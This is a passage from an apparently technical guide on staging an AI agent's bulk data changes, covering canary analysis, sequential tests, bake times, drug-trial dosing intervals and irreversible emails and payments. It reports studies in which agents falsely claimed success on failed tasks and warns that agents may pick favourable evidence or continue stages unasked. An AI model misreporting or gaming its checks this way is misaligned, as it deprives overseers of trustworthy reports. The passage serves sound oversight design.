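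If the company knows roughly where a limit is, it can take smaller steps near it. Running 1, 10 and then 100 percent of the job in equal periods takes the database in the example from 64 percent busy straight to 100. If the stages are 10, 50 and 75 percent instead, response times rise to twice the normal level at the second stage and four times at the third, which is a clear signal to stop and spread the remaining records over a longer period. Small steps don't help much if the limit is unknown or is reached without warning, as with a fraud alarm. They also don't show whether the system could recover from a surge. At 90 percent busy, the database can run without errors for the whole stage, yet one extra request a second from elsewhere would use up its remaining capacity.

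A synthetic test at full volume can reveal unknown limits because it loads every part of the system at once. Such a test takes hours or more on real servers, so Isaacs and colleagues recommend first narrowing down the dangerous settings with their mathematical model, which runs in seconds to minutes, and their simulation, which runs in minutes. These faster methods are less exact. When the researchers repeated their simulated failure on real cloud machines, retries' share of the traffic was 20 percent higher than the simulation had predicted. Even a full test on a copy of the customer database would not include the bank's fraud alarm or the mail provider's filter.

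Testing the live system avoids some of these gaps but can cause the failure it is meant to find. Huang and colleagues describe a peak-load test of a core service at Twitter on a busy day. As requests queued, the programs spent more time clearing unused data from memory, which slowed them down and lengthened the queue. Engineers reduced the load three times, but the success rate stayed below its target for many minutes, until the service restarted. Anyone running such a test has to decide beforehand when to abort it and how to shed load.

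The company can also leave some items unchanged after the last planned stage, such as 10 of the 100 servers in the patching example. About 16 percent of requests would still fail twice, but engineers would quickly see that the unpatched servers can process the failing requests. The drawback is that old and new versions have to work side by side for longer.

Unchanged items are much less useful for comparison when they share capacity with the changed ones. If the conversions overload the customer database, requests for converted and unconverted records slow down equally. Comparing the two groups shows no difference, so the harness could go on to the next stage while the whole service is failing. The harness therefore also has to compare the service's response times with those from before the stage, at a similar hour and on a similar day of the week.

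## Deciding whether the first items went well

The detection formula assumes that the check finds every error in the slice. To come close to that, the company has to choose its promotion signals, the measurements that promotion depends on, before the stage runs. The number of successful writes is a poor signal because the database accepted every address that the comma script garbled.

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest. The third column is for the case where the comma script has converted 20 of the 10,000 records, three of them German.

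| Evidence | In the billing job | Result after 20 records | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state of each item, compared with the intent | Compare the four saved fields with the old line | Three records have no country | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Totals | Count old lines ending in "Germany" and new country fields containing it | Three before, none after | Errors that cancel out, such as two swapped addresses |
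| No changes outside the list | Compare the other 9,980 records before and after | No difference | Every error inside the list |
| Control group | Compare invoice failures for converted and unconverted customers | Nothing until month-end | Small differences |
| Complaints | Count messages about addresses | Probably none | Harm that people don't notice or report |
| No alarms | Look at the monitoring screen | No alarm | Anything for which nobody set an alarm |

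A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the first items went well, because few people complain. If one in ten customers with a wrong address reports it, there is a 73 percent chance (0.9³) that none of the three German customers will. A lack of alarms is even weaker evidence, as Atlassian found when its monitoring raised none during the deletion of 883 sites.

Even the strongest kind of check can test the wrong thing. A check on a converted address has to confirm that it contains what the invoicing program needs, such as a country from a fixed list and a postcode in that country's format. Joining the fields with commas and comparing the result with the old line is not enough. If that comparison skips empty fields, a script that splits the old line at commas will pass even when it puts text in the wrong fields, because no text is lost.

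The check should also read the saved records, not the script's output or a screenshot. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was importing 14 events into a calendar. The file it had downloaded was complete, but a separate check of the calendar's storage found only eight events. In *OpenComputer* (2026), programs that read the exact state of each application agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a language model acting as judge agreed on 95.

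When the company checks for changes outside the list, it may find edits by customers who moved house during the stage. It can use the database's log to separate these from edits made under the agent's account.

Different checks suit different stages. Google advises starting with the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and adding subtler measurements once the group is larger. In the billing job, a person can read all of the first 20 records. In the later stages, a program can check every record while the person reads a random sample.

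### Automated canary analysis

Software companies have automated much of this decision. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe a program with which Google evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes to its live systems every day. It works as follows:

1. A release tool installs the change on part of a service. It then sends the Canary Analysis Service a list of the changed machines, a list of control machines and a time period.
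2. The service collects measurements from both groups, covering at least five minutes.
3. Each check compares one measurement, such as the crash rate, and returns a pass or a fail.
4. The service looks up how the same checks turned out in similar past changes, and ignores failures that are typical.
5. If any other check fails, the whole evaluation fails. The release tool can then withdraw the change or alert a person.

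The service tests only whether the changed group is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either group is healthy. It deliberately omits a confidence score because each release tool would need its own rule for acting on one. The fourth step can fail if a team keeps retrying a harmful change, because the service eventually treats the harm as normal and stops flagging it.

Kayenta, a tool from Google and Netflix, runs statistical tests on measurements that the user chooses and combines them into a single score, according to Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*. It is part of the release software Spinnaker. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* sets out the default procedure:

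1. Kayenta collects each measurement for the canary and for a baseline that runs the old version.
2. It deals with missing values and, if the user wishes, removes extreme ones.
3. It compares the two sets with the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the values together and tests whether one group's tend to rank higher. A measurement fails only if Kayenta is 98 percent confident of a difference beyond a small tolerance, and the difference also exceeds a limit set by the user.
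4. Each group of measurements receives a score equal to the percentage that passed. A weighted average of these gives the total score, from 0 to 100.
5. Kayenta compares the total with two thresholds.

Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with three one-hour runs and score thresholds of 75 and 95. A run that scores below 75 ends the canary at once, and the last run must score at least 95 for the release to go ahead. The baseline should be a fresh copy of the old version, started at the same time as the canary, because a program that has run for weeks has had time to fill its caches.

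An average can hide a serious failure. If 20 measurements form one group and one of them fails, the score is 95 and the canary passes, even if the failed measurement counts lost orders. Users can prevent this by marking a measurement as critical, so that the whole score is 0 if that measurement fails badly enough. The score is also 0 if at least half of the measurements have no data, so a canary doesn't pass just because the monitoring system is broken.

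### What carries over to data changes

The billing company can adopt several of these rules directly. It can treat a lost record or a change outside the manifest as critical, and refuse to promote when a measurement is missing. Like Google, it can keep the program that judges a change separate from the one that makes it.

The statistical comparison is harder to reuse. Davidovich and Chamley write in *Canary analysis* that "a canary is only meaningful if you have traffic to measure". Spinnaker recommends at least 50 data points per measurement in each run, and a slice of 20 one-time conversions can't supply that many. Google warns against measurements that cover a longer period than the canary itself. If errors are counted hourly, for example, a 30-minute canary can be blamed for errors that occurred before it began.

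Because the company can compare each converted address with its original, most of its signals should be absolute, such as a requirement that every record have a country. A relative comparison of lost records doesn't work, because the normal number is zero and Kayenta's ratio of averages is undefined when either average is zero. Canary analysis is still useful for metrics from surrounding systems with steady traffic, such as the customer database's response times or failed logins.

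### Why frequent looks cause false alarms

Suppose the company uses a statistical test to compare invoice failures, and the test gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when run once. If someone runs it ten times as the results accumulate and halts at the first significant difference, about 19 percent of harmless conversions will be halted, because each run adds another chance of a false alarm.

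Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that Netflix's developers ran Kayenta's tests repeatedly to catch problems early. To measure the effect of repeated testing, they simulated 100 comparisons between two identical groups and ran a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two ordinary tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent gave 57 and 64 false alarms. Their sequential test, which accounts for continuous checking, gave none.

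The test estimates, for every possible value, what share of a group's measurements lies at or below it, such as the share of videos that start within two seconds. It draws a band around these estimates for each group and signals a difference when the two bands separate at any point. For a single look after n observations, the band extends

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

above and below the estimate, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate. For unlimited looks, Lindon and colleagues replace this with

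0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 × ln(1612/α)) / n)

where e is 2.718. With α at 5 percent and 1,000 observations, the margin grows from 4.3 to 8.7 percentage points. The wider band has a 95 percent chance of containing the true shares at every look, however many there are. The price is that it takes about four times as many observations to reach the same precision. With two groups, each band uses half of α.

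Netflix has enough traffic that this matters little. The test detected a slowdown in one release after 65 seconds and a playback failure in another after 11 seconds. The company's earlier method would have taken at least 30 minutes.

A test may raise no alarm because it has too little data, even if the two groups differ. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a rule for ending a test with a good result. The developer decides in advance how large a difference would be harmless, and the test passes once the upper limit of the plausible difference falls below that threshold. This is a better condition for promotion than waiting a fixed time without an alarm.

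A slice of 20 is too small for this test. With 20 converted customers and 9,980 others, the test could detect a difference in failure rates only if it were about 64 percentage points. A rise in failed invoices from 1 to 15 percent would go undetected until the third stage. *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, by Lindon and Malek, describes sequential tests for counts, such as numbers of errors, which fit invoice failures more closely.

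A staged operation usually needs only a few looks, one at the end of each stage. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* describes group sequential tests for data that arrives in batches. These tests divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the looks. In the simplest version, a company with four stages allows 1.25 percent at each, so the total cannot exceed 5 percent. Checks that never give a false alarm, such as a check for a missing country, don't need any correction, no matter how often they run.

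### When a model does the checking

Some results vary too much for a fixed rule to check, so a company may ask a second language model to check them. Suppose 1 percent of items are wrong, and the checker flags 80 percent of the wrong items and 5 percent of the good ones. In a stage of 200 items, about two are wrong and 198 are good. The checker would flag on average 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 wrong items and 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 good ones, so only about one flagged item in seven is wrong.

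If the harness halts at any flag, it will halt almost every run. Even when all 200 items are correct, the chance of getting no flags is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. Raising the limit doesn't help much, because a perfect stage produces 10 flags on average and a stage with 1 percent errors produces 11.5:

| Rule for a stage of 200 items | Halts if every item is right | Halts if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
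| Any flag | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 16 or more flags | 4% | 12% |
| A person confirms that a flagged item is wrong | 0% | 80% |

The last rule works far better and requires someone to read only about 12 items instead of 200, but this assumes that the person makes no mistakes. A perfect check of all 200 items would detect a problem in 87 percent of such stages, so the checker's missed errors lower the detection rate by seven percentage points. To use the "any flag" rule and keep false halts to 5 percent or less, the company would need a checker that wrongly flags at most one good item in about 3,900.

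The 80 percent is an average, so it can mislead when one script makes the same mistake on many records. A checking model that handles German addresses correctly will probably flag nearly every bad one, but a model that makes the same error as the script may pass them all, and running it again will not help.

Published figures for agents that check their own work are fairly close to those in this example. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks. The researchers restored each agent's first complete solution, scored it with the official test and compared the score with the agent's own verdict. The agents detected 61 percent of wrong solutions and did not approve about 10 percent of correct ones.

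When an agent found no error, its solution was correct only 52 percent of the time. That figure depends on how many solutions were wrong to begin with. In the address example, an item without a flag is correct 99.8 percent of the time, but this doesn't prove the checker is good, because 99 percent of the items were correct before anyone checked them.

### The acting agent's report

An agent will usually describe how its work went, but the description can be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' descriptions with the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service cases. Agents wrongly claimed success in 45 percent of their failed airline tasks and 48 percent of their failed retail tasks. They did so in only 3 percent of their failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests that independent checking discourages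 false claims, but telecom was the only setting with such checking, and it had only 15 false claims.

Later agents have the same problem. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82 percent of its failed attempts and Codex in 71 percent. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines 45 failed command-line tasks by an agent using the model Kimi K3. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and each time it stated that it had verified every requirement. In three cases it had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something else, such as a fault in its own test. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes agents that reported success after carrying out the same action twice.

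An agent's account of its work can mislead a second model that reads it. Advani asked five models to identify the false claims of success in the conversations. The best of them would rank a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Confident closing words made the models more likely to accept a failed task as complete. None of the five was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *RUIBench*, a fresh model given only the final camera images recognised 70 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 81 percent of Codex's. A checking model should therefore receive the old and new records without the agent's commentary.

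An agent's report is more useful when it reports a problem. In tests by Luo and colleagues, 93 percent of the solutions in which an agent found an error were wrong. The harness can therefore let the agent halt a stage but should not let it promote one. A later section discusses who should have the power to promote.

### Writing the check before the run

If the agent chooses the criterion after seeing the results, it can easily choose one that those results meet. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that an agent can change what it is measuring or select evidence that makes a wrong action look successful. The review recommends fixing the goal and the source of each measurement before the work starts.

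Someone other than the acting agent should write the check, because otherwise the agent's misunderstandings will appear in both the script and the check. An agent that believes every address has four parts separated by commas might check that each field matches the corresponding part, and all the German addresses would pass. The separate checker in *StateAct* receives the original task and access to the computer, but not the agent's messages or its reasons for finishing. It is good at finding missing or unsaved results, but it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, mostly because it had no known answer to compare the values with. The billing company can supply such answers by asking someone who knows German addresses to convert a few by hand before the run.

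A check can still be poor when a different model writes it. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checking programs for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79 to 96 percent of bad solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of good ones. On tasks judged mainly by changes to an application's data, the programs accepted 28 percent of good solutions on average. In the records the researchers analysed, at least 88 percent of each model's wrong rejections came from programs that rejected everything.

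One program was meant to count the office items in an order, but it rejected all nine correct solutions because its list of office items left out headphones. The models had tested some of their programs, but often only on solutions that fit the same mistaken assumption. Yin and colleagues recommend testing a check on several different correct results as well as on wrong ones.

The billing company can test its check before converting any records by running it on hand-converted addresses from several countries, which should all pass, and on the comma script's output, which should fail. Davidovich and Chamley recommend a similar test for software, using a known good version and a known bad one. They also suggest comparing a version with an identical copy of itself, which should always pass. The equivalent for a data change is a trial in which the script writes the old values back unchanged.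 If the check for changes outside the list reports anything during this trial, it is counting changes that the script did not make.

Planted errors also show how many errors a checker misses. If it catches 40 out of 50, its true detection rate is probably between 66 and 90 percent. The company can then correct the rule of three for missed errors. If the checker detects 80 percent of errors and 200 items have no confirmed error, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/(200 × 0.8), or 1.9 percent, instead of 1.5 percent.

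### Gates that stop good runs

Strict checks also halt good jobs. Suppose 5 out of every 100 jobs have a faulty script, and the gate between stages halts all 5 along with a fifth of the 95 good ones. The company then gets 24 halts, 19 of them false. Employees who have investigated several false halts will start to approve the next stage without looking. Google warns that operators may disable or ignore a noisy canary, as some users of its Canary Analysis Service have done, sometimes disregarding a failed verdict and releasing broken software.

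Google advises choosing perhaps no more than a dozen measurements, ranked by how well they indicate harm to users. Processor use, for example, can rise without affecting anyone. The billing company could halt automatically if it finds lost records, changes outside the manifest or missing countries, since these checks rarely give false alarms. If a model flagged a problem or response times rose slightly, the company would only send the affected records to a person.

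The company can also try out a gate before relying on it. Davidovich and Chamley suggest running the analysis alongside real releases without letting it block them, or having a person confirm each verdict, as the navigation company Waze did. Waze estimated that canary releases could prevent a quarter of its incidents. If a signal keeps causing false halts, the company should loosen that signal's limit, but only after the current job is finished, because someone who changes the limit while a job is halted already knows which value will let it continue.

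## Delayed effects and how long to wait

Suppose the billing company's agent converts the first 20 addresses correctly on the 10th of the month, and every check passes. But the invoicing program holds back the invoice of any customer whose address changed that month, as a precaution against fraud. Nobody will notice the problem until invoices go out on the 30th. If the harness promotes one stage a day, the agent will have converted all 10,000 records by the 13th, and no customer will receive an invoice.

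Bake time is meant to catch such errors. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, points out that it works only if problems appear soon enough for a tolerable wait to catch a good share of them. Whether they do depends on what causes the delay:

| Cause of the delay | Example in the billing job | When the error shows | How to see it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | Month-end invoicing holds back an invoice | On the day the job runs | Run the job early for the converted customers, without sending anything |
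| Expiring cache or login | A program still uses its stored copy of the old address, or a login session from before the change | When the copy or session expires | Clear the copy or log in again |
| Slow accumulation | Each converted record adds lines to an error log until the disk is full | After days or weeks | Measure the growth per day |
| Rarely used record | A customer orders once a year | At the next order | Open the record in every program that uses it |
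| Human complaint | A customer waits for a missing letter before calling | When the customer gives up waiting | Call a few customers |
| Expired backup | Someone tries to restore an old address, but the last good backup is gone | At the first attempt to restore | Practise a restore and keep a separate copy |

Triggering a delayed effect early is better than waiting for it. A trial invoicing run for the 20 converted customers would have exposed the withheld invoices on the 10th. If an effect builds up slowly, the company can check the trend. Suppose the error log grows by 5 gigabytes a day after 2,000 conversions and the disk has 50 gigabytes free. An alarm set for a nearly full disk won't go off on the first day, but at that rate the disk will fill up in ten days. These methods work only for delays that someone has thought of, so the company still needs a waiting period to catch the others.

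### Adding time to the detection formula

Let F(T) be the share of errors that are visible after a waiting time T. A randomly chosen record is bad with probability p, and visibly bad by time T with probability pF(T). The chance that a slice of n records shows at least one error by then is

1 − (1 − pF(T))ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent, a sample of 300 records has a 95 percent chance of showing at least one error if errors appear immediately. If an error appears only when the customer next logs in, and customers log in at random, once every seven days on average, the delay follows an exponential distribution. The probability that a given error has appeared after T days is then F(T) = 1 − e^(−T/7). After one day F is 0.133, and the chance of seeing at least one error in the sample drops to 33 percent.

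| Wait | Share of errors visible | Chance that 300 records show one | Records needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13% | 33% | 2,249 |
| 2 days | 25% | 53% | 1,204 |
| 7 days | 63% | 85% | 473 |
| 14 days | 86% | 93% | 345 |
| 28 days | 98% | 95% | 304 |

When the wait is short, lengthening it is better than enlarging the slice. With 300 records and a one-day wait, the chance of seeing an error is 33 percent. Doubling the wait raises it to 53 percent and doubling the slice raises it to 55 percent, but the larger slice damages about six records instead of three. After 14 days, most errors that will ever appear have already appeared, so doubling the wait adds only two percentage points, while doubling the slice raises the chance from 93 to 99.5 percent.

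The case for waiting is much stronger when the effect depends on a scheduled job. F is then zero until the job runs, so no slice, however large, can show the problem before that day. If the company converted 5,000 addresses on the 10th, it would know no more about withheld invoices on the 29th than if it had converted 20.

A clean result also rules out less when errors take time to appear. Suppose the company waits one day after each of the first three stages and rechecks all the converted records each time. At the end of the third wait, the first 20 records are three days old, the next 200 are two days old and the latest 2,000 are one day old. Multiplying the size of each group by its F and adding the results gives 323, so the 2,220 records provide about as much evidence as 323 would if errors appeared immediately. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 0.9 percent,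 compared with 0.14 percent if there were no delay.

All of this depends on F, which the company rarely knows. It can look up how long earlier errors took to surface, but that history leaves out errors nobody has found yet, so it makes delays look shorter than they are.

### Waiting times at Amazon and Microsoft

In an account AWS (2021) sent to NIST, the US standards agency, AWS engineer Clare Liguori describes an automated pipeline that releases software in waves of regions. The pipeline typically waits at least an hour after changing the first server or other small unit in a wave, at least 12 hours after the first wave, and at least two to four hours after each later one. A release reaches every region in about four or five business days. If a serious alarm goes off during a wait, the deployment system restores the old version.

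AWS puts its longest wait near the start, when little of its service has changed. That limits the damage from errors that are common but slow to appear. A long wait after a very small slice would achieve little, however. In the login example, 20 records watched for 14 days have only a 16 percent chance of showing an error. The billing company should put its long wait after a stage of a few hundred records.

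Many faults appear only when someone uses the changed part, so, as Brooker notes, waiting doesn't help if nobody is using the new version. AWS therefore makes its pipelines wait for a minimum amount of activity, such as 100 requests to a particular function, as well as a set time. The billing company could require that at least 200 of the 300 converted customers have received an invoice before the agent continues.

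But 100 requests at night may all be of one kind. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, sets its waits so that each change runs under the "full spectrum of load", from office workers in the morning to gamers in the evening. Its releases start in canary regions, complete regions that host some of Microsoft's own services and a few invited customers. They then go through a pilot phase on more varied hardware before spreading to more and more regions, with a wait between phases.

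For software teams in general, Microsoft suggests that 24 hours is usually enough to expose hidden bugs, provided the period includes peak use. Evidence from Azure only partly supports this. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which describes the system that monitors Azure's releases, reports that most catastrophic faults occur within an hour of a change. It also describes a fault that surfaced only after more than 32 hours, and machines that crashed 24 to 72 hours after a networking software update. A 24-hour wait would have ended just before the first of these crashes. The update's script had missed one hardware version, leaving old firmware running with a new driver. Microsoft Azure's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* adds that some faults take several days to appear.

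These figures come from servers in constant use, where failures such as crashes leave a trace. An address that one program reads once a month can be wrong for much longer without any signal, so the one-hour figure is of little use for the billing job.

### Tracing a late fault to its cause

The longer an error takes to appear, the more other changes could have caused it. Azure carries out more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45 percent of its clusters receive several on the same day. Gandalf has to work out which one to blame:

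1. It forecasts how often each kind of fault should occur, based on the past 30 days, and flags large deviations.
2. Each fault counts as a vote against every update that the same machine received before it. A fault that came before an update counts as a veto, because the update can't have caused it.
3. Gandalf adds up the votes that fall within 1 hour, 24 hours and 72 hours of the update, and over the whole period since. It gives these four totals weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1.
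4. It drops an update from suspicion if the machines that show the fault during its rollout make up less than 80 percent of all those with the fault.
5. It blames the update with the highest score, with a reduction for older updates, and a separate model decides whether the damage is wide enough to stop the release.

If Pᵢ is the number of votes in window i, wᵢ its weight and B the number of vetoes, the score in the third step is

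Σ wᵢ × log((Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1))

Suppose ten machines fail, each 30 hours after receiving update A and 20 minutes after receiving update B, and there are no vetoes. B's votes fall within all four windows, so its score is 15 × log 11. A's votes fall within only the two longest, so its score is 3 × log 11. Gandalf therefore identifies B as the cause, which would usually be correct.

Gandalf blames the wrong change when an old change causes no failures until a new one triggers them. In one case, a faulty update deleted an important folder but caused no immediate failure. When a customer's operating system update later touched that folder, faults appeared, and Gandalf blamed the operating system update.

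Gandalf runs both a quick and a slow analysis. The quick one covers the hour before and after each change and reaches a decision in about five minutes. The slow one covers 30 days, takes about three hours, and can stop a release that the quick one let through. Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that hosts customers' machines. When it attributed a failure to an update, it was correct 92.4 percent of the time, and Li and colleagues report that no bad update to that software caused a major outage. These results come from Gandalf's developers at Microsoft and their co-author, and the outage claim would miss any outage that an update caused but nobody traced to it.

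The billing company has far fewer changes to sort through, but several agents may edit the same records during a two-week wait. If the harness stores a job number and a time with every write, an employee who finds a bad address a month later can look up which job produced it.

### One person before the others

Researchers who give a new drug to people for the first time also have to decide how long to wait between participants. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) write in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that the infusions took place ten minutes apart. Severe headaches began a median of 60 minutes after infusion, and never before 50, so almost all of the men had received the drug before the first headache began.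 Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, though all survived.

According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the trial's researchers planned to observe this first group for 14 days before giving a higher dose to the next, but they left too little time between individuals for a reaction to show. Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned that interval. All six men had symptoms within about an hour and a half, so waiting two hours after the first man would probably have spared the other five.

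The Society called for a "proper interval" between dosing one person and the next, long enough for problems to emerge. It also asked researchers to state how long laboratory results take to come back. In the London trial, an outside laboratory analysed the blood samples, so the results were not available as the men's condition worsened. The billing company has the same problem if its failed-invoice report arrives a day late, because the report available after a one-day wait includes none of the new failures.

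European regulators issued guidance after the London trial and revised it in 2017, the year after a participant died in a French trial. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* recommends that one person in each group receive the drug before the rest. The length of the wait depends on how the drug behaves in the body and how much is still uncertain. Researchers also have to review the data from all earlier groups before starting each new one. The guideline gives the example of a trial that requires 48 hours of safety data, in which a serious event occurs on day seven. The next group may already have received the drug by then, but the event can still affect the decision about the group after that. A staged bulk operation should likewise recheck its oldest records at every gate, since they have had the most time to develop problems.

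Regulators apply the rule with some flexibility. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the British regulator accepts trials that do not start with a single participant if the researchers justify it.

In two later trials, researchers fit the wait to the risk. In *First-in-Human Phase I Trial to Assess the Safety and Immunogenicity*, a test of a Covid-19 booster, each group of 12 began with one volunteer and a 48-hour wait. Two more volunteers followed at least four hours apart, then another four volunteers, and the last five after a further 48 hours. In *Pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability of fosmanogepix IV to oral switch*, volunteers took a drug for seven days. In the early groups, one person on the drug and one on a placebo completed all seven days before the others began, because effects that build up with repeated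 doses might not have appeared after a shorter wait.

Drug trials differ from bulk operations in three ways that limit the comparison. First, testing on one person reliably reveals only reactions that affect nearly everyone. TGN1412 harmed all six men, but a single first volunteer would miss a reaction that affects one person in ten 90 percent of the time. Drug trials accept this because each extra person at risk matters so much, whereas a company can usually put a few hundred addresses at risk if it knows how to restore them. Second, later groups in a drug trial often receive a higher dose, so they test something new, while a bulk operation makes the same change to more items. Third, researchers can estimate a drug's delay from animal tests and from its level in the blood, but a company has no comparable way to predict when a customer will next open an account.

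### A job of minutes and a wait of days

The billing agent's script can convert all 10,000 records in about a minute, but a week of bake time after each of the first three stages stretches the job to three weeks. An employee who sees 20 perfect conversions on Monday will be tempted to tell the agent to finish the rest, and an agent may decide to do so without being told. It may also misjudge how long it has waited, because a model has no clock and gets the time only from text that the harness or a tool supplies.

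People are also tempted to continue a rollout despite evidence of a problem. During one Azure release, Gandalf flagged failures in the canary regions. The team responsible thought the failures were unrelated to its update, and the release manager asked to bypass the warning. Gandalf flagged the release again in the pilot phase, and this time the team investigated and found that its update was at fault.

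Amazon and Microsoft therefore don't leave the wait to whoever wants the change. At Azure, central policies set the bake times. At AWS, the pipeline handles the wait after a developer hands over a change. A team that needs a shorter wait, for example for a security fix, has to review the change with some of the company's most senior engineers, and engineers then watch the release. EMA lets researchers extend a review period within limits set in advance, but requires a formal amendment to the trial plan to shorten one. A company could give its harness a similar rule, so that anyone can lengthen a wait but only a named person can shorten it.

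By the time promotion is due, the session that started the job may be gone. Someone may have closed the window, or compaction may have removed the details. The harness should therefore save the following outside the conversation:

- the manifest, and the time at which each record changed
- the date on which the wait ends, and the minimum activity required by then
- the promotion signals and their limits
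- the location of the saved originals
- the name of the person who decides

A new session can then start from this file instead of an old summary. Before it converts the next group, it should check the manifest for customers who have moved during the wait. If nobody makes a decision by the due date, the job should stay paused. AWS's pipelines don't start releases at night or on weekends, and many teams also exclude Fridays, because engineers take longer to respond at those times. A wait that would otherwise end on a Saturday should run until Monday.

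### Keeping the originals long enough

Once the agent has converted the remaining 7,780 records, the company can only watch for errors and repair them. It therefore needs to keep the originals after this last stage for at least as long as errors can take to appear, plus the time needed to investigate and restore.

In the login example, 14 percent of errors take longer than 14 days to show, 5 percent take longer than 21 days and 1 percent take longer than 32. At an error rate of 1 percent, the last stage contains about 78 bad records. If the company deletes the originals after two weeks, roughly ten of those errors will surface after the old addresses are gone. Ordinary backups can also expire without anyone connecting them to the job. If a company keeps nightly backups for 14 days, then two weeks after the job every remaining copy contains the converted addresses. It is safer to store the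 originals with the manifest and give them their own expiry date.

Deletions need the same protection. After its accidental deletions in 2022, Atlassian designed a delayed deletion process in which a request to delete a site first suspends the site and its products for 14 days. During that time, users can't open them, administrators see a notice, and an administrator can ask for the site back. The system deletes the site only after the 14 days end.

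During the suspension, users lose access to the site and complain while Atlassian can still restore it. A hidden backup would also preserve the data, but if the site kept working, nobody would notice the mistake until the real deletion. Customers noticed the 2022 deletions within minutes, so a 14-day suspension is ample for a site that people use every day. It may be too short for one that a company opens only for its yearly audit. Atlassian could suspend a site for longer if people rarely logged in over the past year.

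## Messages, payments and publications that cannot be taken back

Atlassian has 14 days to restore a suspended site, but nobody can withdraw an email once a customer has read it. Suppose the billing company finds that it has overcharged all 10,000 customers and asks its agent to refund each of them and email them a corrected statement. If the first 20 statements go to the wrong people, the company can stop the agent before it sends the other 9,980, but 20 strangers have already seen someone else's bills, and restoring the database can't undo that.

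The detection formula assumes that the company can bear the harm done in the slice. The harm from outward actions such as messages, payments and publications falls on real people and often lasts. Staging limits how many people an error reaches, but it doesn't undo the harm to them. The company should therefore learn as much as it can before the first real message goes out.

### Errors everyone receives and errors a few receive

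A broken link in a bulk email affects every customer, and so does a unit error. If the agent enters refunds in cents where the payment program expects euros, for example, everyone gets 100 times too much. A single test is therefore enough to reveal either problem. Sending the same email to a second customer does more harm and adds no information.

Wrong names and attachments usually affect only some customers. Suppose 50 customers, 0.5 percent of the list, share a name with someone else on it, and the agent attaches the other person's statement to their emails. The company would have to send 598 emails for a 95 percent chance of including at least one such mistake, and on average about three of those emails would disclose someone else's bills.

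For any rare error, the slice contains about three wrong emails on average, because it has to contain about 3/p emails and a share p of them is wrong. Checking the result of each email before sending the next limits the harm to one disclosure, but a live slice can't reveal this kind of error without harming someone. However, most such errors are visible before the email is sent, because the account number on the statement doesn't match the customer's.

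### Substitutes for a live slice

Several tests can replace part of a live slice:

| Substitute | What it can prove | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own test addresses | The link works and the amounts have the right unit | Whether each customer gets the right statement |
| Drafts held for review | Names, amounts and attachments match the records | Delivery and people's reactions |
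| Delay before dispatch | Nothing by itself, but it leaves time to cancel | Everything that nobody checks during the delay |
| Consenting first recipients | Delivery, and whether readers understand the email | Reactions of people who did not agree to take part |
| Token payment of one cent | The account exists and accepts money | The size of the real payment |
| Bank prenotification | The receiving bank accepts the account number | Whether the account belongs to the right person |
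| Authorisation before capture | The card works and the customer has enough money | Objections that customers raise after they pay |

Drafts are the most useful of these for the refund emails. The agent can write all 10,000 without sending any, and a program can compare every name, amount and account number with the customer's record. The company then doesn't need a sample to estimate how often a rare error occurs, as long as the error is visible in the draft. A person can then read a few dozen drafts at random for mistakes that no rule covers, such as a rude sentence. Only the harness should have permission to send, so the agent can only prepare drafts.

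The company can also redirect all 10,000 emails to its own inbox. This tests the mailing program as well as the text, but not the customers' addresses, because the redirection replaces them.

Holding emails in the outbox for an hour before dispatch helps only if someone uses the time to check them. Nobody outside has received anything yet, so nobody can report a problem. Bake time differs because the first batch has already gone out, and recipients may complain or a payment may bounce.

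Staff or volunteers can agree to receive the email first, and they may notice that it reads like a fraud attempt. But they tend to be more patient than other customers, and they can't consent on behalf of a customer whose statement is sent to them by mistake.

Before making a payment, a company can test the account by sending one cent and asking the recipient to confirm the exact sum, which also shows that the recipient has access to the account. In the ACH network, which carries many US bank transfers, a company can send a prenotification, a zero-dollar entry that lets the receiving bank reject a bad account number before any money moves. The bank doesn't have to check that the name matches the number, so if the agent has swapped two customers' accounts, both prenotifications may pass.

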